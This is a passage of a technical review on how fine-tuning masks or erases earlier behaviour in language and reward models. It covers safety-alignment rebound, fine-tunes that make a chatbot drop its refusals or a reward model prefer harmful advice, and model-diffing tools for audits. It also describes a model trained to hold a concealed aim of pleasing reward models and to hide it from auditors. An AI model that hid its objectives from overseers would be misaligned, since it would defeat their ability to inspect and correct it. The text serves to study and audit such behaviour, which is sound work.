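The second and last rows are the fairest comparison because both models start at 12%. After 30 updates, the model that could once write twists had reached 56%, against 31% for the other. Almost all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, which would make the difference nine stories against five. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the control never reached.

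### When the old ability did change

Jain and colleagues found wrappers under gentle fine-tuning, but the pattern did not hold under stronger fine-tuning. For a second set of models, they compiled a short counting program into the weights so they could see which letters the network attended to. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the network still attended to the letter a, and further training at a very low rate restored the old skill. After fine-tuning at 0.1, the attention to a had disappeared and the skill did not return. In the trained models, too, the classifier found less information about a when the learning rate was higher and pretraining had included little practice with b.

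The claim that fine-tuning masks pretrained behaviour is therefore about a range of settings. It is hard to say where a small reward-model fine-tune falls in that range, because a learning rate that is gentle for one network and optimiser may be destructive for another.

A model that answers "number of a's plus one" still has to count the a's, so the design of the task ensured that the old computation survived. Reversing a preference may work in the same way. A reward model that learns to favour harmful advice still has to tell it from sound advice, and the simplest change is to flip the sign of a distinction it already makes. Puri and Prakash's reversed models fit this picture in one respect, because the internal states for sound and harmful advice, averaged over all the tokens of a response, stayed almost as far apart as before. But counting, unlike a value, is an ability with a correct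 answer. Finding the count inside the network shows that the ability is there, whereas finding the difference between sound and harmful advice doesn't show which one the model would favour if a wrapper were removed.

A fine-tune on an unrelated subject doesn't have to reuse the old preference. If it doesn't, the counting experiments give little reason to expect that the preference will survive or that it will be lost.

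### The larger dataset pulls harder

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a fine-tuned language model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity", and explain it by the amount of data. "Alignment" here means the training after pretraining that makes a model safe and helpful.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. Likely text gets a short code and unlikely text a long one, so text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and text with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Ordinary training lowers the average of −log₂ p, which is the same as shortening the code. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets at once does best overall by fitting the largest one well. If something then disturbs the model, the fit to the smaller datasets should suffer most. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs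 joined end to end, where a single force stretches the stiff spring less than the soft one:

F ∝ |D| · ΔKL(model, D)

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and corresponds to stiffness, and ΔKL is how much further the disturbance moves the model's output from that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, so if the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance should move the model 100,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

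The theorem behind this formula doesn't support that conclusion. It describes a model trained on all the data at once, whereas alignment happens after pretraining, in steps that never use the pretraining text. The theorem's result also has the wrong sign for the conclusion. The paper measures fit as a constant minus the code length per symbol, so a higher value means a shorter code and a better fit. It proves that this value rises for both datasets when someone adds a little unrelated data, but the paper treats this rise as a loss.

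Suppose there are four possible answers, and a large dataset contains answer A 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. A small dataset, a hundredth of the size, has the same proportions but with B as the most common answer, and the added data has C as the most common. For a model that fits the mixture perfectly, adding a little of the C data lengthens the code for the large dataset very slightly. It shortens the code for the small dataset by about 100 times that amount, because it makes A less dominant. The ratio matches the theorem, but the added data improves the fit to the small dataset, so the case for elasticity has to rest on the experiments.

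### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues call the first effect resistance, and tested it by checking whether a model is easier to train back towards an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on one dataset at a time and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forward) and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, by margins from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.096 (0.2268 against 0.3229).

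A lower loss doesn't establish a pull towards pretraining, even though the result is impressively consistent. The loss on a set of generated answers depends on both how unpredictable the answers are and how far the model is from their source. If the earlier copy writes more predictable answers, the backward direction will have a lower loss even when the distance is the same. The later copy also passed through the earlier copy's state during training, which may lower its loss on that copy's answers. The earlier copy was also already fine-tuned, so the experiment never trains a model back to its pretrained state.

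The second effect, rebound, is that more heavily aligned models revert faster. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster after a little opposite training and ended lower, after the decline levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (up to three trillion tokens). The pattern also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the second stage, and when they trained on the negative reviews first.

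But training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negative reviews. A model that starts out very positive assigns them lower probability, so it gets larger updates and its positivity falls faster, whether or not pretraining has any influence. This doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended up less positive, although they may have learned more about writing film reviews in general and so learned the negative ones more easily. The TinyLlama result is the best evidence that pretraining data plays a role, because the copies share a design and differ in how long they were pretrained. But longer pretraining also makes a better model, which may learn faster from any new examples.

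### Replications and a different explanation

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reproduced the rebound with newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using 8,192 examples in each stage and repeating each run three times. Models trained to be safe quickly returned to their starting level after training on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on bad advice returned just as readily after a little training on good advice. The second result needs the same check on answer length as the recovery that Rao and colleagues studied.

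Their theory explains the rebound without a pull from pretraining. Each supervised training step raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probabilities of the answers the model currently gives. In the simplest case, with a single token, the second effect changes the model's safety in proportion to

−q Σ aᵢ² + (1 − q) Σ bⱼ²

where q is the probability of a safe answer, the a's are the probabilities of the different safe answers when the answer is safe, and the b's are the same for unsafe ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time with a single fixed sentence, and spreads its other answers evenly over ten alternatives. The result is −0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings as well, the result is −0.08. The theory thus predicts that narrow training data produces fragile behaviour. Neither pretraining nor the size of any dataset appears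 in the expression.

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. All the models started at the same level of safety, but those trained on narrower sets lost it faster. This also happened when the second stage used the Alpaca instruction data, which the researchers treat as unrelated to safety. Alpaca is not neutral here, however, which weakens the result as evidence of masking. Every model in the study had first been warmed up on the same Alpaca data, so the second stage repeated earlier training. Alpaca also consists of examples in which the model does what the user asks, the opposite of refusing.

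In another of their experiments, training models back to their earlier behaviour evidently masked part of the fine-tuned behaviour without restoring the original model. The researchers trained models in one direction and then back, until the behaviour matched the starting level (within half a percentage point for safety). When they repeated the first training, models that had received more of it the first time relearned faster. The reverted models also still gave the first-stage answers a higher probability than the original model did. In one run with Gemma, the average log-probability per token on the safe answers was −1.38 before any safety training. After reversion, it was −1.15 for a model that had received 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 for one that had received 1,024. Familiarity with the topics, which both stages share, may explain part of this.

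### Which examples cause the return

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that equally large sets of harmless examples can do different amounts of damage, so dataset size doesn't by itself determine how far a model reverts. They took 15,000 harmless instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset and measured the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how much training on it would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned copies of an aligned Llama model on sets of 3,000 examples selected in different ways.

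| Examples used | Harmful requests answered | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original aligned model) | 3.2% | Not reported | 0 |
| Middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

A Qwen model showed the same order, answering 2.1% of harmful requests before training and 5.8%, 12.7% and 18.4% after. Among datasets of the same size, the damage to Llama's safety varied about sevenfold depending on which examples were chosen. The models trained on large-gradient examples also ended up closer to the pretrained model, which is consistent with reversion.

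Bach and colleagues interpret these examples as points where training reverses earlier alignment, but their evidence on the direction of the gradients is modest. In the last layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than mid-sized ones did, and in the middle layers there was no difference. Answer length may be a more ordinary explanation. The examples with the largest gradients had answers of about 12 tokens on average, compared with 55 for the mid-sized group, and many asked the model to classify something or answer a closed question. Aligned chatbots write long answers, so training them on short ones requires large changes. A model that learns to reply in a few words may stop explaining its refusals even if training isn't moving it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

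*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning across tasks and models, in line with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. Dataset size may matter too, but the content and variety of the examples and the training method all change the outcome.

### What a reward model could return to

When a language model reverts, it returns to the word probabilities it had after pretraining. Pretraining doesn't produce reward scores, so a reward model has none to return to. It could revert either to the tendencies of the underlying language model or to what the reward model learned from labelled pairs.

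After medical training, the Llama model whose preference Puri and Prakash reversed favoured harmful advice in 87.6% of pairs. If unrelated training then lowered that figure to near zero, the preference learned from labelled pairs would have returned. If the figure settled at around a quarter, the underlying language model's own rate, and both models made errors on the same pairs, the language model would be the more likely source. Matching errors on individual pairs would be more informative than the percentages.

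Researchers could run the same comparison on the politeness control. Its mistakes may only reflect its reduced margins, but if most of them are on pairs that the language model also ranks wrongly, they might be an early sign of reversion to pretrained behaviour.

Training on 26 million preference pairs gave the reward model little protection against a fine-tune on 1,000. Under elasticity, the old preference might still rebound once the harmful training stopped, but the theory makes no clear prediction about where it would rebound to. The Bradley–Terry loss is also a code length, but for the labels rather than the text. Each label takes at most one bit if coded efficiently, so the labels for 26 million pairs hold at most 26 million bits, or about three megabytes. Pretraining compresses trillions of tokens of text under a different loss, and the theory provides no way to weigh one against the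 other.

The fixed-feature argument is also a reason not to expect a return to pretrained behaviour, because training on unrelated pairs would leave a newly reversed margin unchanged, just as it would an old one. If the margin did revert during such training, either the states themselves must have changed or the pairs must only have seemed unrelated.

### The nearest experiment to a reversion test

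No published study appears to test reversion on a reward model with a scalar head. The closest experiment uses DPO, with the language model's implicit reward in place of a scalar score. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train an instruction-tuned, eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference and then on another. They measured the implicit reward margin for the first preference after each stage. A margin of zero means the model separates the chosen and rejected responses no more than it did before either stage, so reversion to the original model would move every margin towards zero.

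| Dataset | First preference | Second preference | Margin for the first, after stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless | Helpful | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Anthropic | Helpful | Harmless | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose | Coherent | 4.05 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent | Verbose | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 14.07 | 16.93 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 0.62 | 1.23 |

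Four of the six margins shrank, none of them to zero, and both margins on the PKU-SafeRLHF data grew. A general pull back to the original model would not produce that growth, though a weak pull could still exist if the preference taught in the second stage outweighed it. Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives and found them nearly perpendicular, so direct opposition between them doesn't seem to explain why the four margins shrank. They did not add a third stage of unrelated training, which a reversion test would need.

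For a LoRA-tuned reward model, it is better to merge the adapter into the weights before that third stage. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks the trainable parameters a little at every step. If the adapter is still separate, weight decay shrinks the fine-tune itself and moves the model back towards its original weights. The old preferences could then return even if the fine-tuned model had kept no trace of them.

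## Facts that a fine-tuned model seems to forget but still holds

Facts allow a cleaner test of masking than preferences do. Suppose a fine-tuned language model no longer gives the right birthplace for Anna or Ben. Retraining it on Anna's birthplace can't teach it Ben's, so if it then gets Ben's right too, it must have held that fact all along. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this logic in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* to study what they called spurious forgetting.

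### A collapse within 150 updates

The researchers invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, chosen almost entirely at random. They trained a small language model on biographies of 100,000 of these people, and then to answer questions about people from that group. Next, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 updates, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

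To find out how many of the old facts the model still held, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it saved during training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copy from update 150 answered nearly all of them correctly, and the copy from the end of training answered 96% correctly. So the model had kept almost all the facts. It had lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular kind of question.

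They report a similar recovery in a chatbot, but that evidence is weaker. After training on ten examples of total obedience, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from refusing every harmful request in a test to refusing 0.2% of them. Training on ten refusals then brought the refusal rate back to 99%. But refusing is a single habit, unlike thousands of separate facts, so the ten refusals might have taught it again rather than recovered it. The researchers don't report results for a control model that had never learned to refuse, which would help settle this. Most preferences raise the same difficulty. For example, a few comparisons in which the frank answer wins can teach a general preference for frankness.

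The researchers also compared ways to prevent the collapse in the biography experiment.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the new task's weight change | 23% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in a stored 20% of the old questions | 77% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in a stored 50% of the old questions | 81% | 99.9% |

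Freezing the lower layers worked better than any other method that needs no old data, but the model still got more than half of the old questions wrong. Zheng and colleagues say freezing helps because it prevents changes that start in the lower layers and build up toward the output. It is unclear whether freezing would help a reward model as much. Le and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Llama reward models with the original language model layer by layer and found the drift concentrated in the middle and final layers. We can't tell from this alone which weights caused the drift, since a change in a lower layer also changes the states of every layer above it.

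### A collapse that reverses itself

In the biography experiment, the model needed old questions to recover. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where a model recovered through continued training on the new facts alone. They randomly split the possible answers to each kind of question into two halves. They trained a small language model on facts about 2,000 people whose answers came from the first half (group A) and 2,000 whose answers came from the second (group B). They then fine-tuned it on facts about 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

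Recall of the group A facts fell to 53% by update 30, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined to 75%. The training data contained no group A facts, so the model can't have relearned them, which makes the recovery unusually good evidence of masking. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts didn't collapse and was still 94% after 1,000 updates.

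In a version of the model without feed-forward layers, recall fell further, to 12%. But for 86% of the group A facts, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in the same half. The answers that outranked the right one came mostly from the other half.

This can't fully explain the first experiment. Zheng and colleagues drew the old and new people's attributes from the same lists, and Palit and colleagues saw only gradual forgetting under that condition. Zheng and colleagues' model had also learned to answer questions in a separate stage after learning the biographies, which may have made that skill easier to disrupt. Palit and colleagues suggest only that their mechanism may be one form of lost task alignment.

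### Why every old fact moves the same way

To explain the collapse, the researchers built a memory with only two weight matrices. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and an answer. The key is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e is a random direction particular to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. A normalisation step rescales the state to a fixed length, and the second matrix turns the result into a number for each possible answer.

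The old facts collapsed, recovered and eroded only when the keys shared a direction, the new answers were concentrated in one half of the possible answers, and the model included normalisation. With less sharing between keys, or with new answers from both halves, the old facts declined gradually. Without normalisation, they collapsed and never recovered.

The collapse follows from the gradient. For a new fact b, let δ_b be its error at the hidden state, the direction in which moving the state would raise the loss fastest. The gradient of the loss with respect to W₁ is then δ_b k_bᵀ. Averaged over n new facts, gradient descent changes W₁ at the rate

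dW₁/dt = −(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ

An old fact a is not in the training data, but its state is W₁k_a, so it moves whenever W₁ does:

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap between any new key and any old key is close to α. Putting α in place of each overlap gives

dh_a/dt ≈ −α × (average of the new errors)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. This movement is the common shift. The average error is large at first because the model spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves, while all the right answers lie in one. The shift also comes early because each new fact's error changes that fact's state with weight 1/n, while the part shared by all the errors changes every state with weight α. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, these weights are 1/128 and 1/2.

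A small example shows how a shift can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first indicates which half of the possible answers an answer belongs to, and the second indicates which answer it is within that half. Boston is (−1, 1), Paris (−1, −1), Tokyo (1, 1) and Lima (1, −1), and an answer's score is its dot product with the hidden state. The hidden states for two old facts, whose answers are Boston and Paris, start at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Fine-tuning on people from Tokyo and Lima moves the first state by (3.3, −0.5) and the second by (2.7, 0.5), an average of (3, 0). The scores for the first fact, without normalisation, are as follows.

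| State of the Boston fact | Boston | Paris | Tokyo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, (−1, 2) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| After fine-tuning, (2.3, 1.5) | −0.8 | −3.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| After subtracting (3, 0) | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −2.2 |

After fine-tuning, the model answers Tokyo, although it still scores Boston above Paris. Subtracting the average shift restores Boston as the answer, but its lead over Tokyo is now 1.4 instead of 2. The lost 0.6 comes from the part of the shift specific to this fact. Palit and colleagues made the same correction to the output scores of their small language model, and where recall had fallen lowest, the correction raised it from 53% to 99%.

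### How normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation fixes the length of the state, so a larger shared part means a smaller part specific to each fact. This helps the new facts early in training, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers, but it hurts them later.

For a new fact whose answer is Tokyo, the state is (s, −1) while the model still favours Lima and (s, 1) once it has learned the fact, where s is the size of the shift. Dividing the state by its length and turning the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives the following probability of Tokyo.

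| Shift s | Before the model learns the fact | After it learns the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 16% | 65% |
| 3 | 30% | 57% |

At first, increasing the shift to 3 helps training. Once the model has learned the fact, reducing the shift towards 1 helps instead, and since the old facts share the same direction, their states move back too. Without normalisation, raising the shift from 1 to 3 would still help after the fact was learned (78% to 88%), so training would not reverse the shift.

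The general result has the same form. Apart from a positive factor, the shift grows at the rate

ℓ · γ(shared) − s · γ(individual)

where ℓ is the length of the individual part, and each γ measures how strongly that part of the state favours the right answer over the model's current guesses. The individual margin, γ(individual), starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and turns positive as the model learns the new facts, which pulls it back. The full version of this equation predicted the measured shift in the minimal memory to within 1% of its range.

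The recovery is incomplete because the pull weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and because the second weight matrix keeps some of its own bias towards the new answers. The movement specific to each fact also has no restoring force. It depends on chance overlaps between old and new keys, so it accumulates as long as the model makes errors on the new facts.

Preventing the temporary loss of old facts during training did not prevent the permanent loss. When the researchers removed the shared direction from every update, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 updates it was 45%, compared with 51% without the intervention. A fine-tune that looks harmless at first may therefore still erode what the model knows.

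### A test on OLMo 2

The small models met the three conditions by design. Palit and colleagues tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts, of which the model initially recalled 87%, and fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new facts. One kind was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and the other was about real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

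With the invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded, as in the small models. With the real products, it fell more slowly and never recovered. The researchers attribute this difference to the names. A product's name is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, but a person's name is no clue to a randomly assigned employer. With the products, they argue, the shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training does not remove it.

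They then edited the weights. For each of the 112 matrices in the model's layers, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and subtracted the part along its strongest singular direction. If all the new facts cause the same shift, that shift should dominate the difference and appear in this direction.

| New facts | Updates | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after the edit | New facts, as trained | New facts, after the edit |
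|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored most of the lost facts in both cases, including those that further training never brought back. It also removed much of the new knowledge, so it may only undo part of the fine-tune. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size changed nothing, but this is a weak control because real inputs barely activate a random direction. Removing the second-strongest direction would have been a stronger test.

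Comparing the models at equal recall of the new facts is more convincing. When the edited model recalled 34% of the product facts, it still had 88% of the old facts. At the point in training when the unedited model also recalled 34% of the product facts, it had only 73% of the old facts. The edit therefore produced a combination of old and new knowledge that the model never had during training.

The product result suggests that whatever the new examples have in common helps the model learn them quickly and generalise, but may also keep the old facts hidden. However, the two sets of facts differ in other ways, such as the number and kind of possible answers, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. They also expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on realistic data than in their minimal memory.

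Both research groups also found less forgetting when the fine-tuning data covered fewer new people. In one of the small models, recall stayed above 90% with 250 or fewer. But a small dataset can still cause a large drop. The fall to 28% in OLMo came from just 250 invented people with four facts each, although every fact appeared in several phrasings.

### Which part of an update to remove

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) recommend nearly the opposite edit, keeping the strongest singular directions of each weight update and deleting the weak ones, which they regard as noise from training. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value. They fine-tuned two language models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score by at least three points, the edit recovered 81% of the drop on average,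 and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks.

The two edits may repair different damage. In the minimal memory, each old fact picks up a small random sample of the whole update, so deleting many weak directions should reduce each fact's own drift. Deleting the strongest direction instead removes the shift that the facts share. Nobody has tried both edits on the same model, so this explanation is a guess. The loss of new knowledge fits it, since *Watch the Weights* (2025) also argues that the strongest directions carry the main abilities a fine-tune adds.

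Abro and Tahir's method would have no effect on a typical LoRA fine-tune. A rank-32 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has at most 32 nonzero singular values, so the median singular value is zero and a cutoff based on it removes nothing.

### Whether a preference could be hidden the same way

Nobody has looked for a common shift in a reward model, so applying this mechanism to preferences is inference. A score that is a plain dot product with the head w gives some protection. If fine-tuning adds the same vector u to the states of both responses, the margin is

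w · (h_a + u) − w · (h_b + u) = w · (h_a − h_b)

and the shift cancels. A language model recalling a fact has to rank the right answer above every other answer in its vocabulary, including those the shift favours. A reward model only compares responses whose scores have all shifted by the same amount.

But Llama and Qwen reward models have a normalisation layer just before the scalar head, and a shift before this layer doesn't cancel. Suppose the head is (1, 0), the state is (3, 4) for a frank response and (0, 1) for a flattering one, and fine-tuning adds (4, 0) to both states.

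| | Frank | Flattering | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, before the shift | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No normalisation, after the shift | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Normalised, before the shift | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Normalised, after the shift | 0.87 | 0.97 | −0.10 |

With normalisation, the shift reverses the preference, and subtracting the shift would restore the original margin exactly. I chose states of very different lengths to get a reversal. If both states have length 5, such as (3, 4) and (0, 5), the margin only falls from 0.60 to 0.24. A common shift may therefore be more likely to weaken a preference than to reverse it.

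The Bradley–Terry loss also makes a large common shift less likely to arise. Leaving normalisation aside, its gradient pushes the chosen response's state along w and the rejected one's state equally hard against w. In the minimal memory, one training pair would therefore move an old response's state in proportion to

(k(chosen) − k(rejected)) · k(old)

Both keys contain the shared direction μ, so its contribution cancels. Only the difference between chosen and rejected responses remains, and if that difference is a value, the training changes the value directly. The penalty that keeps scores near zero instead pushes both states the same way. When both scores start well above zero, it would move every state against w.

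Such a shift might explain some of the compression in Puri and Prakash's politeness control, since they used the penalty. In the minimal memory, a common shift also made the old states more alike after normalisation, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.54.

But the control's average margin shrank more than the spread of its margins did, so the change can't have been the same for every pair. The compression also showed no sign of reversing during training, although 63 updates may be too few for a reversal.

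The harmful fine-tunes are more like the case of the real products than that of the invented people. Every training pair ranked harmful advice above sound advice, so whatever direction the model learned for that difference would keep helping with new pairs. Continued training on those pairs should therefore not restore the old preference. The change could have left the earlier preference stored underneath, as the wrapper did in the counting experiments, but it could equally have replaced it.

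Removing the strongest direction from each weight update of a reversed reward model would be a first test that takes little compute. If the model then preferred sound legal advice again, that alone would be weak evidence that it had kept this preference through fine-tuning, because the edit subtracts part of the fine-tune, as weakening an intruder dimension does. The edited model would have to prefer sound legal advice more often than any training checkpoint that prefers harmful medical advice as often as it does. Even then, the medical preference might be stronger and so survive a partial undoing better. A reward model trained from the start to prefer harmful advice in every domain should therefore go through the same edit as a control.

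## How to find out what a fine-tune changed

In most experiments so far, researchers knew what the fine-tuning data contained, but someone who downloads a specialised reward model may have only the developer's short description of it. A general benchmark is little help, since the reward models reversed by fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful pairs lost only about five points on RewardBench 2. For language models, researchers have built tools that compare a fine-tuned model with its predecessor, an approach called model diffing.

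### Traces on unrelated text

A narrow fine-tune changes a language model's internal states even on text that has nothing to do with the training, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the original and the fine-tuned model and recorded the states at a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

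δ(j) = average over samples of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(original, j)]

The samples have little in common, so averaging cancels most of what is specific to each and leaves a constant shift. The researchers turned this shift into words in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and noted which words came out. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's states while the model answered unrelated questions. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on lists of numbers. With the shift added, its reply to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included "a cozy cat coffee".

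The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice, six had learned to play a game in which they kept a word secret, and one had learned a strong preference for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its description from 1 to 5.

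| What the agent received | Questions it could ask | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For the models that gave bad advice, the agent only had to name either the subject or the fact that the advice was bad. The method therefore finds the general subject reliably, but the details much less often. In a reward model the details matter more, because an auditor who learns only that the subject was medicine can't tell whether the fine-tune favoured sound or harmful advice.

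Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related words whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's states along δ with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, so the shift along δ had helped on that data. On ordinary text the loss fell in two of the three, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for comparison directions.

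Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, even when it made up only one part in eleven. When half the data was ordinary text, no agent averaged above grade 2. Training on fewer documents also left weaker traces, and broad chat training left almost none. The mixing experiments used 40,000 fine-tuning documents, so it might be harder to tell what a fine-tune on 1,000 preference pairs changed.

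The method requires the internal states of both models, but the earlier model doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. For ten of the false-fact models, the agent did about as well when the comparison used the pretrained model from before chat training. An auditor who can't get the general reward model might therefore use the language model it was built from, although the difference would then include the effects of all the preference training.

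### Diff Mining and a model with a hidden aim

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the models' outputs. They worked with logits, the raw numbers that a language model turns into probabilities. For token v after text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = logit(fine-tuned; v, x) − logit(original; v, x)

With the recommended settings, the procedure lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. It then reports the tokens that appear in the most lists, out of 30,000. The two models must share a tokenizer, but the auditor doesn't need access to their weights.

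If a fine-tune raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, Diff Mining can detect the change even though the token will still almost never appear in an answer. It found more relevant tokens than the activation differences at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. A variant groups tokens whose probabilities rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. The method also picks up format, since a third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

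The researchers also tried Diff Mining on a model from an auditing game. As Kocher and colleagues describe the game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The model's hidden aim was to please reward models by acting on these claims, and further training taught it to conceal them. Teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with it, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

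On an open replication built from a 70-billion-weight Llama, the most frequent tokens included several forms of "AI", and "Kotlin", "chocolate", "atomic" and "decimal". Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 claims. The matching claims varied with the text used. For example, Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which match a claim that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers.

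An auditor without the list would learn less than "a third" suggests. The 52 claims cover so many subjects that words such as "math", "Tech" and "population" are likely to fit one of them. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how many matches to expect by chance. From "Kotlin", an auditor would know to look at that programming language, but not that the model believes reward models penalise one feature of it. Still, a short list of places to look is more useful than guessing. The model in the game is a language model with beliefs about reward models, not a reward model, and nobody has reported a similar test on a reward model.

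### When the output is a single score

Both methods produce a list of words, which a reward model with a scalar head can't do. Nadaf (2026) points out that most tools for reading language models have this problem. Nadaf's open-source library for studying reward models, *reward-lens*, replaces the vocabulary matrix with the scalar head w.

For activation differences at the final layer, that gives w · δ. Leaving normalisation aside, this is the average change in score on unrelated text. Only margins are meaningful, so an auditor needs the change in a margin, with r₀ for the earlier model and r₁ for the fine-tuned one:

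[r₁(x, a) − r₁(x, b)] − [r₀(x, a) − r₀(x, b)]

The auditor has to choose the responses a and b to calculate this, so they already need some idea of what may have changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) decodes a middle-layer difference by its effect on the model's later output, which works better where the middle layers don't yet represent words the way the output does. In a reward model, that effect would reduce to a single gradient that is easy to compute, but the result is again a number.

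Diff Mining could be adapted more directly. Exhaustive token search already scores every one-token answer to a question, so an auditor could run it on both models and rank the tokens by how much their scores changed. That ranking is misleading, though, if the fine-tune has compressed the scores, for example by dividing them all by ten.

| One-word answer | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
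| Honesty | 30 | 3 | −27 |
| Comfort | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Revenge | −10 | −1 | +9 |

The answers are in the same order as before, but "revenge" shows the largest gain. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation before subtracting removes this effect. This step is necessary because Puri and Prakash found compression of about this size in all their fine-tunes of the Llama reward model.

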